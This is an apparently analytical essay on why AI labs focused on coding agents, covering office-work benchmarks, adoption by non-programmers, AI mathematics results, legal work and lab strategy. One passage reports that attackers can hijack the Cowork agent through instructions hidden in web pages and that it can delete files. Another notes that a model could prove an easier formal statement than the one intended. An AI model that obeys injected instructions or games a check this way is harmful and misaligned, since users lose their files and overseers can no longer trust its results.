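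*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence. It describes an agent with tools for editing and running code, searching and browsing the web, and opening files. The agent beat the best published results by 9.1 percentage points on both a software test and tasks in a simulated company, and by 1.3 points on a test of general assistance. This supports Sottiaux's claim about the harness, since one small set of tools was enough for all three. The result doesn't show whether training a model on code makes it better at office work.

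The best-known test of office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced professionals in 44 occupations created its tasks from their own work. Artificial Analysis runs a version that gives models a command line and web access. It has also built a harder test, AA-Briefcase, in which models work on business projects that involve thousands of files. Both tests produce Elo ratings, which rise when graders prefer a model's work to a rival's, though AA-Briefcase also counts how many specific requirements the work meets. The table shows each company's best rating in late 2026, from Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* and *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

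| Company | GDPval-AA | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1866 | 1811 |
| Meta | 1857 | 1729 |
| Moonshot | 1856 | 1672 |
| Alibaba | 1809 | 1685 |
| DeepSeek | 1746 | Not in top 15 |
| Google | 1733 | 1697 |

Anthropic's nine-point lead on GDPval-AA is well within the margin of error, but its 82-point lead on AA-Briefcase is not. This fits the idea that the company best known for coding should also do well at office work. OpenAI fits less well, because none of its models is in the top 15 on either test, although Artificial Analysis may not have ranked OpenAI's newest models. Meta comes second on both tests without a similar reputation for coding, though its models may also code well.

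GDPval's tasks are fairly self-contained. According to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), the median task in its public set comes with one reference file and takes an expert 2.3 hours. An AA-Briefcase task can require a model to search hundreds of files, including emails and chat messages that contradict each other. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model when the benchmark launched in June, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models often missed important files or produced nothing usable, while stronger models more often failed by overlooking a requirement, sometimes one hidden in the files.

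Running more code didn't guarantee better work. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran about 60 scripts or calculations per task but finished about 720 points behind Fable 5. The models that made the best-looking documents looked at their pages before submitting them much more often than other models did.

None of these results isolates the effect of training on code, because the leading models differ in many other ways and labs can also train them directly on office tasks. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer, in which adding code to a model's pretraining text improved its scores on tests of reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%. But those tests don't cover parts of office work such as finding out what a client wants.

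### How far non-programmers use coding agents

OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex on individual accounts grew 137-fold between August 2025 and June 2026. The increase is so large partly because Codex started as a tool for developers. In July, OpenAI said more than one million people were using it for work outside software. That is enough for a substantial business, but only about a thousandth of the number who use ChatGPT.

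Adoption is uneven among legal staff. Johnston and colleagues found that, among those with business accounts, Codex wrote 1.9% of the average user's output tokens, far below the average for engineers. But it wrote 17.6% of the group's combined output tokens because, as with engineers, a few heavy users raised the total.

Adoption inside OpenAI was much faster. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from almost nothing in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, then to about 75% within a month. OpenAI's staff had unusual advantages, but the contrast suggests that habits, lack of training and limited access to files were holding back office workers elsewhere, along with the model's own limits.

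Some of this use is still programming. Johnston and colleagues found that technical operations were a large part of Codex use even among people in other jobs, although sales, marketing and recruiting staff also used it heavily for documents. Axios noted in January that turning a prototype made with Claude Code into secure business software often took a skilled programmer.

Sottiaux's condition about safety also remains hard to meet. Anthropic warns that Cowork can delete files if it misunderstands an instruction, and that attackers can take control of it by hiding instructions in web pages. The company advised users to watch for suspicious actions, but Willison thought it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program.

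### The leaked OpenAI memo

In a memo on strategy for the second quarter of 2026, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, acknowledged that coding had given Anthropic a head start, but argued that a narrow focus on it could become a liability as AI spread from developers to every team and industry. The Decoder summarised the memo in *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*.

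Dresser reasoned that a strong model is no longer enough because companies also want AI that fits their existing workflows and security controls. Each workflow they connect to a supplier's system makes that supplier harder to replace. A bank's finance department might therefore choose an agent that connects safely to its accounts over one that writes better code.

The memo was meant to help OpenAI sell against Anthropic, and its description of Anthropic as narrow was already out of date, since Cowork had launched in January. OpenAI had itself refocused on coding and business customers that March, and it built Codex technology into its July agent for office workers. It evidently thought coding skill was useful far beyond software, even as it criticised Anthropic for depending on developers.

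These positions are compatible, because coding skill can be useful for all computer work even if most of the people paying for it are programmers. The low average bill of Claude Enterprise users who don't write code supports Dresser's concern. Office work may become the larger market, but the published figures don't yet show it earning as much as coding.

### What the explanation predicts

If labs competed on coding because code can operate other software, they should offer largely the same agent to office workers, even for work that no program can score and that customers don't yet pay much for. Cowork and ChatGPT Work fit this prediction. If labs chose coding because it is easy to check automatically, they would instead favour other work with clear right answers. A lab that wants to automate AI research has little reason to connect its agent to sales software. Developer revenue and fast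 feedback are reasons to stay close to programmers, though a lab might still expand to find new income, for reasons unrelated to code.

The explanation also predicts that a model trained further on software alone will get better at building financial models and preparing reports. A lab could test this by comparing copies of a model with and without the extra training, but none of the published studies does so. A company that led on office tasks while far behind on coding would be evidence against the explanation.

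This explanation is weakest on timing. Anthropic was surprised when developers used Claude Code for things other than coding, which suggests that it had not chosen coding in 2024 as a route into all office work. The use of code for other computer work gave labs a strong reason to keep investing in coding agents in 2026, but there is less evidence that it was why they started.

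## Whether automatic checking is enough without paying customers

Software is easy to test and programmers are well paid, so automatic checking and revenue explain coding's lead equally well. Fields with only one of those advantages can help distinguish the two explanations. Labs should have competed as hard over mathematics as over coding if automatic checking were enough, and as hard over legal work if revenue were enough.

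The table covers five fields. In it, spending means what employers and clients already pay people to do the work, because labs hope to win that money.

| | Large spending | Small spending |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Software: tests run in minutes, and programmers earn high salaries | Mathematics: a program can check an answer or a formal proof, but few firms buy theorems. Competitive programming: contests come with hidden tests, but nobody needs the finished programs |
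| Hard to check | Law: experts disagree about what makes a good contract, and clients pay high fees. Customer service: a program can confirm a refund but not good treatment, and companies employ large staffs | None of the five (poetry would fit) |

### Contests

Competitive programming is the closest comparison to software development, because both are coding. OpenAI emphasized contests when it introduced o1, but many developers still preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic said it gave contests less weight when it trained the next Claude model. Contest problems are at least as easy to score as real bugs, so ease of checking can't explain why Anthropic gave them less weight. Anthropic may have been presenting weaker contest scores as a deliberate choice, but the model also sold well.

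Labs continued to pursue contest results even when few customers wanted solutions to the problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within days of each other.

### How a computer checks mathematics

The simpler way to check a model's answer automatically is to ask a question with one correct answer, such as a large number, and have a program compare the model's answer with it. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard math problems, works this way.

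Checking a proof needs a different method. Someone first writes the statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and the model writes the proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark that applies this method to 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget.

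Mathematics is easier to check than software in one way, because a valid proof covers every case, while a test suite tries a program on only some inputs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, made with Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), but the Lean community certified the result the next day. No group of maintainers could review a program of that size so quickly.

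The weak point is the translation into Lean, because a model could prove a formal statement that is easier than the original. The Lean community therefore used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved the standard version of the hypothesis. A written proof can also differ from its Lean version. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch between the two proofs OpenAI released for one of its results. The Lean proof establishes the result, but it doesn't show that the written argument works.

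### Progress in 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In the summer, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with proofs in Lean. In September, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its new model, reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

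Five days after independent testers published their first results for that model, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem produced by a stronger internal model. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians hadn't known whether a smooth flow could break down. The model proved that it can, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

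On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and settled special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. On 26 October the company announced further results, including proofs about the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The Riemann hypothesis was resolved less than a month later.

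Models therefore improved very quickly in a field with few paying customers. Automatic checking would explain this, but OpenAI hasn't said how it trained the model. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model evidently didn't need one every time. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the published information wasn't enough to tell whether the system was a step towards general intelligence or only combined Lean with artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to verify.

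Mathematics also isn't fully separate from coding. Writing Lean is a kind of programming, and OpenAI's agents could run code while working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI used Codex to combine the most useful ideas from different groups of agents. Some of the progress in mathematics may therefore be a by-product of labs' spending on coding, which makes mathematics a less independent test than it appears in the table.

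### How hard labs competed on mathematics

For a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, the labs competed intensely over mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They set their new model to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours, so OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes.

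It gave some groups the versions of the problem that called for a proof and others the versions that called for a disproof. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI later learned that the rumour was about Alpöge and New York University professor Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a different version of the question, for fluids without viscosity. A public dispute over credit followed.

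A lab that moves 10,000 agents in a week probably considers the work important, but the cost was small by these companies' standards. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Anthropic was spending about $108 million a day on computing and infrastructure that quarter, so $15 million would have covered less than four hours of that spending.

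The October results cost even less. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for each. Even if all 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total would be $400,000 to $4 million. These figures exclude the cost of training the model, which could be far larger, but OpenAI can also use the model for work that customers pay for.

The labs' products differ more than their announcements do. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on quality and cost. GPT-6 Astra in Codex matched Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at less than half the cost per task, while the newer Fable 5.1 scored three points higher than either.

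OpenAI gives many mathematicians free access to its models. In July 2026 it promised free access to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*), and in November it raised the number to 200,000 (*Broadening access to AI for scientists*). OpenAI gives up very little revenue by doing this, since charging 200,000 people $20 a month would bring in $48 million a year, or about 0.1% of its revenue run-rate in August.

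The theorems themselves also bring in little money. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, which wouldn't have covered the cost. Kovac reports that practical uses may be years away, if they come at all (*What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to emerge once mathematicians understand the ideas (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

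Understanding is also the part of mathematics that Lean can't check. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and object to companies using famous problems "as a benchmark". Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that many people may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof. In software, code can similarly pass the tests without being what maintainers want, but customers' complaints and payments give labs a reason to close that gap.

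The company that led in mathematics had a lower revenue run-rate than Anthropic, which led in software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. A comparison of two companies proves little, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs won customers by being good at whatever was easiest to check.

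### Law and customer service

Law has paying customers, but legal work is hard to check automatically. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) list law among 11 fields where they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars of revenue.

Models have improved at legal work without a program to score it. In Anthropic's 2024 comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3 Opus, legal experts preferred the newer model more often than people judging coding in conversation did. Preference rates don't measure how much better the newer model was, and its largest coding gains appeared in tests of agents. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that fast progress requires automatic checks.

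There is less evidence about how reliable models have become at long legal jobs. The best model scored 12% on Kan and colleagues' benchmark in November 2026, but that score covers all 11 fields, including software, so it doesn't show that models are worse at law than at other fields.

Sales to lawyers seem to have grown more slowly than sales to programmers, though the evidence is indirect. Published breakdowns of Anthropic's revenue don't separate lawyers from other customers. But its business users who don't write code spend little on average, and the average legal user among OpenAI's business customers makes little use of Codex.

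One reason may be that automatic checks help the buyer as well as the lab. Suppose a lawyer takes five hours to draft a contract. If a model drafts it in minutes but the lawyer needs four hours to check it, the firm saves less than one hour. A programmer with a good test suite saves more time because the tests can reject many bad patches before anyone reads them. Even if customers spend a lot on a field, that spending doesn't turn into revenue for a lab if they have to redo much of the model's work to trust it.

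Only part of customer service can be checked automatically. The October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better than its predecessor on TAU-bench's simulated airline tasks. But TAU-bench scores an agent by comparing the airline's records with what they should contain, so an agent that gave the right refund after an infuriating conversation would still pass.

### How the two explanations fit together

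Automatic checking probably explains much of why coding models improved so quickly, but revenue explains more of why labs invested so much in them. A lab deciding what to train for has to consider both how much a model will improve per dollar and how much customers will pay for the improvement.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a lab can spend $1 million on training to raise a model's success rate by five points in software or mathematics, but by only one point in law. Each point brings in $2 million of sales in software or law, and $10,000 in mathematics. The lab would earn $10 million from software, $2 million from law and $50,000 from mathematics. It would put software first, even though mathematics is as easy to improve and legal customers pay as much for each point. Better graders for legal work would raise the return on law even if legal customers paid no more per point.

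This reasoning is consistent with labs working on mathematics. If a small budget is enough to make a model prove famous conjectures, a lab may well spend it, as OpenAI did. But automatic checking alone doesn't seem to have been enough to make labs compete on products and prices in mathematics, as they did in coding.

### Mathematics as advertising or as a test

A rival view is that labs used mathematics to impress people who would pay for something else. In June 2026, the mathematician Michael Harris complained of claims "amplified by industry PR" (*Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*). OpenAI's post about the October results had 15.2 million views by the next day, and the company said its goal with Navier–Stokes was to report on its models' progress. If publicity was the motive, then revenue also motivated the work on mathematics, and the field belongs further to the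 left in the table.

Labs may instead have used mathematics to measure whether a model can do research. Open problems suit this purpose because their answers can't have been in the training data and a computer can check the proofs. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for those fields. In *Our new blog for science*, it links faster discovery to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. A lab that hopes to automate AI research would have a further reason to want such a test.

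The choice of problems is only weak evidence that publicity was the motive. Of the October results, 90 concerned problems on one AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems. Anyone seeking publicity would favour famous problems, but so would researchers looking for hard ones.

Labs' internal records would provide much more evidence. If labs worked on mathematics mainly for advertising, they should have spent the most on it around launches and share sales, and cut back once the headlines stopped. If they used it to test research ability, they should have run the same problems on models they never announced, kept the failures, and used the results to decide what to train next. Records of how much computing power and how many staff each lab gave to coding, mathematics and law since 2024 could also be used to test the larger claim that labs followed what was easy to check. Spending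 on mathematics that stayed close to the level of coding before the publicity of 2026 would be strong evidence for that claim.

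## Whether labs planned for coding or followed the customers

Labs may have focused on coding because they decided early, before anyone was paying much for it, that writing software was the ability most worth training. Or they may have sold general models to whoever would buy them, noticed that programmers bought the most, and given programmers more of what they wanted.

The order of events helps show whether a lab planned for coding or followed its customers, because if it had a plan, there should be evidence of it from before coding brought in much revenue. But companies keep their plans private, and executives tend to remember a success as something they intended. What a lab wrote in 2023 is therefore better evidence of its intentions that year than what its executives said about them in 2026.

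### OpenAI's early start

OpenAI released Codex, its first coding model, in 2021. In March 2023 it closed outside developers' access to Codex, then a free, limited beta, and recommended the general-purpose GPT-3.5 instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. It gave developers three days' notice. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called this a "major strategic misstep" because it made OpenAI look unreliable just as competition was growing. OpenAI then said it hadn't realised how much people liked the model, and promised to keep supporting it for researchers.

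OpenAI kept working on code after it closed Codex. Its newer general models could also write programs, and a year later they were still slightly ahead on coding tests. But OpenAI had no coding agent of its own until April 2025, and until then many of the programmers who used its models did so through other companies' tools, such as Copilot and Cursor.

ChatGPT probably explains much of that gap. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It launched ChatGPT that November with an older model, partly to practice running such a service before GPT-4 came out the following March. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test the chatbot, so he didn't expect the public to love it. Demand broke one system after another, including the login system,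 and engineers hurried to move faster code from research into the public service. OpenAI closed Codex, a free beta for developers, in the month GPT-4 launched, when it was probably not the company's main concern.

Video also competed with coding for resources. Brockman has said that the Sora video models are a different branch of technology from the GPT models, and that limited computing power makes it very hard to develop both. OpenAI kept its image generator because it runs on the GPT architecture. But Brockman was explaining a 2026 decision, and he didn't say how much computing power Sora had taken from coding in earlier years.

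Stratechery suggested that OpenAI's success with consumers had made it late to business customers. Brockman agreed that there was "some truth" in the idea that the company was late to agents. He also called ChatGPT's billion users an investment that would pay off as models improved.

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman in April 2026 what Anthropic had seen earlier. Brockman replied that OpenAI had always worked on coding and had the best results in programming contests, but its model had "never seen someone's real world codebase", which is much messier than a contest problem. He said OpenAI got very serious about this around the middle of 2025 and set up a team to list the gaps and build training environments that included the mess of ordinary work, such as odd interruptions.

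Some of that work had started earlier. OpenAI released its cloud agent in May 2025, and in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, two members of the agent's team explained how they had trained its model to go beyond competitive programming and do real software work. OpenAI had also helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, which gave it a way to measure how well its models repaired large existing projects. It knew about the weakness and had the means to work on it, but it had many other things to do.

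### How Anthropic found programmers

Two of Anthropic's co-founders say they had no business plan. Dario Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that at first "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Tom Brown recalled in an August 2025 interview, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, that they didn't know whether they would make a product.

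According to Summify's summary of the same interview, Anthropic had a version of Claude working inside the messaging program Slack by mid-2022. It held back a public launch because it was unsure how the product would affect society and lacked the systems to serve many users. After ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic launched Claude as a chatbot and through an API. The company did not see clearly that it had a product people wanted until Claude 3.5 and its coding.

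Anthropic was growing quickly before then. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to well over $4 billion by the middle of 2025. These figures are evidently annualised. The first $100 million came from customers buying a general model, before Claude was known for coding. Revenue then grew tenfold in 2024, so the growth rate doesn't show when programmers became the most important buyers.

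Anthropic could conceivably have ended up in a different market, such as legal work. In its own comparisons, the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet impressed legal experts more than it impressed people judging code in conversation. If law firms had changed suppliers as readily as Cursor did, Anthropic's executives might now say that they had planned to focus on legal work all along.

In August 2025, Amodei said on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, that he thought coding had grown mainly because programmers are close to the people who build AI and quick to adopt new tools. He added that Anthropic had focused on coding and that its models were good at it. He also said that OpenAI and Google were very focused on consumers, which helps explain why Anthropic met less resistance in selling to businesses.

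Later in the conversation he listed areas where Anthropic does more than the immediate profit would justify, because it thinks the work is worthwhile. The list included science, medicine, the developing world and defence, but not coding. He said that getting another $200 million from a coding start-up would take about a tenth of the effort of winning a defence contract with a ceiling of that size. This makes coding sound like an easy source of revenue that funds the other work. But leaving coding off the list doesn't prove that Anthropic had no other interest in it, since a company doesn't have to justify work that is also profitable.

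Some of Anthropic's customers committed to coding before it did. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell told Anthropic in an interview that his team started at the end of 2022 on the premise that all software would eventually pass through models. Replit, which lets people build apps by describing them, chose Claude for its coding in early 2024, according to Anthropic's *The Problem Solvers*. Anthropic therefore had at least one customer that cared mainly about code while it was still preparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that established its reputation.

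### Signs of an earlier plan

Anthropic's 2023 fundraising document is the most detailed early record of its intentions. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reproduces part of TechCrunch's report on the document from that April. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen major industries. It planned to build a model called Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the strongest AI then available, which would require spending $1 billion over 18 months. The uses reported at the time included answering emails, doing research, and generating art and books.

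Anthropic also predicted in the document that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This resembles the argument for automating AI research, but the leaders could also pull away by earning more and buying more chips. Anthropic did not single out programming in any of the reported passages. It planned to enter a dozen industries and had not yet chosen one to focus on.

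Anthropic's internal test of agents fixing code in real projects is a better sign of early intent. Anthropic must have built it before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when most programmers had not yet shown any preference for Claude. The test covered the kind of messy work that Brockman says OpenAI neglected. But a test costs far less than a training programme, and a company worried about what autonomous models might do would also want one for safety reasons. Anthropic hasn't said how much it trained the model on similar tasks.

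Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's head of science, dates the change of priorities later. In The Decoder's *Anthropic has moved away from chatbots to focus on complex tasks*, he says the company shifted its focus from chatbots to work such as research and programming at the end of 2024. By then it had released both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Copilot had added the model to its menu. If Kaplan's date is right, Anthropic made coding a company-wide priority only after customers had responded. Some of its staff must have been working on coding sooner, because the models had already become much better at coding with tools.

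Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has made the strongest claim that Anthropic planned its focus on coding. He says the company had long bet that coding was the path to safe AGI, or human-level AI, and intended to teach a model to write code, then to use tools, and then to use computers. Anthropic's releases roughly follow that order, since the October 2024 upgrade of Sonnet came with a feature for operating a computer. But Cherny joined only in September 2024, according to Platformer, when many programmers already preferred Claude. He can report what his colleagues believed when he arrived, but he wasn't there for any decisions they had made a year earlier.

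Claude Code began as a side project, but that is weaker evidence against a plan to focus on coding than it seems. Anthropic may have discovered the product by accident while deliberately training its models for coding. Cherny worked in an experimental division that he compared to Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, according to Bloomberg. Labs that give engineers room to experiment hope they will make unplanned discoveries like this one.

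Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, told Kahn that the company makes a product for a particular profession only if doing so helps solve a hard problem in general intelligence or speeds up progress towards superhuman AI. This rule combines planning with following customers, because the long-term aim limits the choices and customers pick among them. Claude for Financial Services met the first condition, because financial models take many steps of reasoning. Claude Code met the second, because it could write code for future models. An internal team tries out ambitious products, and the company looks to sell those that work.

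Krieger spoke in December 2025, after Claude Code had become a large business. In a summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) from six months later, Amodei attributes the focus on businesses and coding to the company's values and to trust. He had earlier emphasised how fast programmers adopt tools. These reasons are compatible, but they were all given after the success they explain.

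| Date | What happened | What it suggests about coding | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI closed access to Codex | A general model could replace a coding product | Reports at the time |
| April 2023 | Anthropic's fundraising plan became public | Coding was not singled out in the reported passages | Reports at the time |
| Early 2024 | Replit chose Claude | A customer wanted Claude for coding | Anthropic, looking back |
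| June 2024 | Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic was already testing coding agents | Anthropic, at the time |
| End of 2024 | Anthropic turned from chatbots to complex tasks | Programming became a priority | Kaplan, looking back in 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI got serious about real codebases | Contest results had not been enough | Brockman, looking back in 2026 |
| July–August 2025 | Estimates of Anthropic's coding revenue appeared | About $1.6 billion a year from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code | Reports at the time |

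Anthropic's managers would have seen the revenue growing long before the press reported it, so money could have influenced them well before the date in the last row. Replit's choice suggests that customers could have influenced Anthropic as early as the start of 2024. The internal test shows that Anthropic cared about coding agents by June 2024. These dates are too close together to establish whether customer influence or Anthropic's own interest came first.

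The most likely sequence is that Anthropic began with the general aim of building very capable models, and some of its researchers saw coding as an important part of that. Programmers then responded more strongly than anyone else, and by the end of 2024 the company had made their work a priority. If Anthropic also hoped to automate research, that was probably a reason to welcome these customers. By the company's own timeline, its staff were copying short snippets from chatbots until 2025, so automating research was still mostly a hope.

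### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

OpenAI had good reason to copy Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, figures that the two companies gave investors showed Anthropic earning $3.1 billion from its API and OpenAI $2.9 billion, Kahn reports. Anthropic, a much smaller company, had overtaken OpenAI in sales to developers building on their models. Some of those developers had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The design company Figma had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude for Figma Make, which turns typed instructions into working apps.

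OpenAI released its first two coding agents within three months of Claude Code's release, so imitation can't fully explain them. A few engineers could write a terminal program in that time, but training a version of o3 for software work and building a service to run it probably took longer. OpenAI had most likely started before it saw Claude Code.

The case for imitation is much stronger for OpenAI's refocus in March 2026, since Fidji Simo called Anthropic's gains a wake-up call when she told staff about the change. Brockman gave Kantrowitz a different explanation the following month. He said the technology had matured, OpenAI needed to see it used in real work to develop it further, and there wasn't enough computing power for everything. He said the priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and he didn't accept that OpenAI was simply moving from consumers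 to businesses.

Simo and Brockman may both have been honest. A shortage of computing power explains why OpenAI had to drop something, but not why it dropped video rather than coding. Brockman's technical reason helps explain that choice, because better GPT models improve both the assistant and the coding agent, while better video models improve neither. Even so, Simo was addressing employees about a competitor that was winning customers from OpenAI, while Brockman was explaining the decision to the public. The competition Simo described also explains the timing, whereas computing power had been scarce for years.

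Google looks more like a follower, because its public moves came after other companies had shown how much programmers would pay. Claude's popularity with programmers was already well known when Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Google didn't make coding agents central to its strategy until 2026. It may have had long-standing plans that it didn't publish, though, and its cloud business gave it a separate reason to want programmers as customers.

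A lab that followed a rival into coding may still have had a strategy. It may have believed for years that coding models would help it do research, but spent little on them until a competitor showed that customers would cover the cost. The lab would then have acted when it did because of the competitor, but kept going because of its older belief.

### Records that would settle the question

Anthropic's training plans for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be the most useful documents. They should show when the company began collecting tasks from real software projects, how much computing power it gave them, and why the researchers said they needed it. If the researchers gave building future models as their reason in early 2024 or before, the plan came first. If they quoted complaints from Replit and other customers, Anthropic was responding to demand. Anthropic's complete 2023 fundraising document would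 also help, because it should list the industries the company meant to enter and how much it expected to earn from each.

For OpenAI, the staff lists are the most important evidence. If the people who had worked on Codex moved to ChatGPT after November 2022, the chatbot did displace coding. If they stayed and worked on programming contests, OpenAI chose the wrong kind of coding, a training mistake that couldn't be blamed on its consumer business. Its orders for training environments would show when it turned to real codebases. A large order from 2024 would mean that OpenAI acted on its own judgement, whereas a jump just after Cursor and Copilot began offering Claude would suggest that it was trying to win back customers it had lost.

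## Whether better coding has sped up AI research

A lab that chose coding early because it expected coding models to help build their successors was relying on an effect that nobody had measured. By the autumn of 2026 there were several measurements, but people often quote a figure for one of three separate quantities as evidence of another: the share of a lab's code that AI writes, the share of its research that AI leads, and the rate at which its models improve.

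AI can write all the code for a research project without leading the research or making the lab's next model better. For example, a researcher might think of a new training method, have Claude write all the code to test it, and find that the method is useless.

The table compares Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which reported on its own pace in October 2026. The Google figures come from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

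| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Over 90% of contributions in September 2026 | Most production code |
| Work led by AI | 26% of AI research and development in August 2026 | About 12% of code changes needed no human steering or contribution |
| Rate at which models improve | About twice the earlier rate, by METR's estimate | No significant speed-up |

### Code written by AI

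Anthropic's figure of more than 90% comes from its October filing. The company also reported that each engineer contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). These figures measure Claude's share of the code and the increase in code per engineer, but not who decided what the code should do or whether it was useful.

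In June, Anthropic had estimated that code had increased about eightfold. According to Tokenfeed, the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. A survey of 130 employees gave a fourfold gain, which the company also thought was too high. If the June and October figures use the same baseline, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Research is unlikely to have sped up nearly that much in three months.

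Thomas Kwa of METR used Amdahl's law to interpret the eightfold figure. If coding takes half of researchers' time, even instant coding can at most double their results. If each result also needs a fixed amount of code, the amount of code they write can at most double too. By the same reasoning, a 45-fold rise in code would require everything other than coding to have taken only about 2% of researchers' time.

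Since that is implausible, engineers must now be writing much more code for each result. Some of the extra code may be for experiments and tools that nobody would have bothered to build by hand, and some may be waste. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions, but the limit shows why nobody can infer a research speed-up directly from the amount of code written.

OpenAI's comparable figure has the same weakness. According to The Decoder, its researchers' token output more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Yet OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that no model in that family reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

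### Research led by AI

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision throughout, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

Models can rate far more work than people have time to read, but they may give Claude too much credit. Researchers settle many questions at a whiteboard or over lunch, and a model that sees only written records would miss those decisions. If Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, that could also explain some of the rise. Anthropic could check for both problems by asking researchers to rate a sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings.

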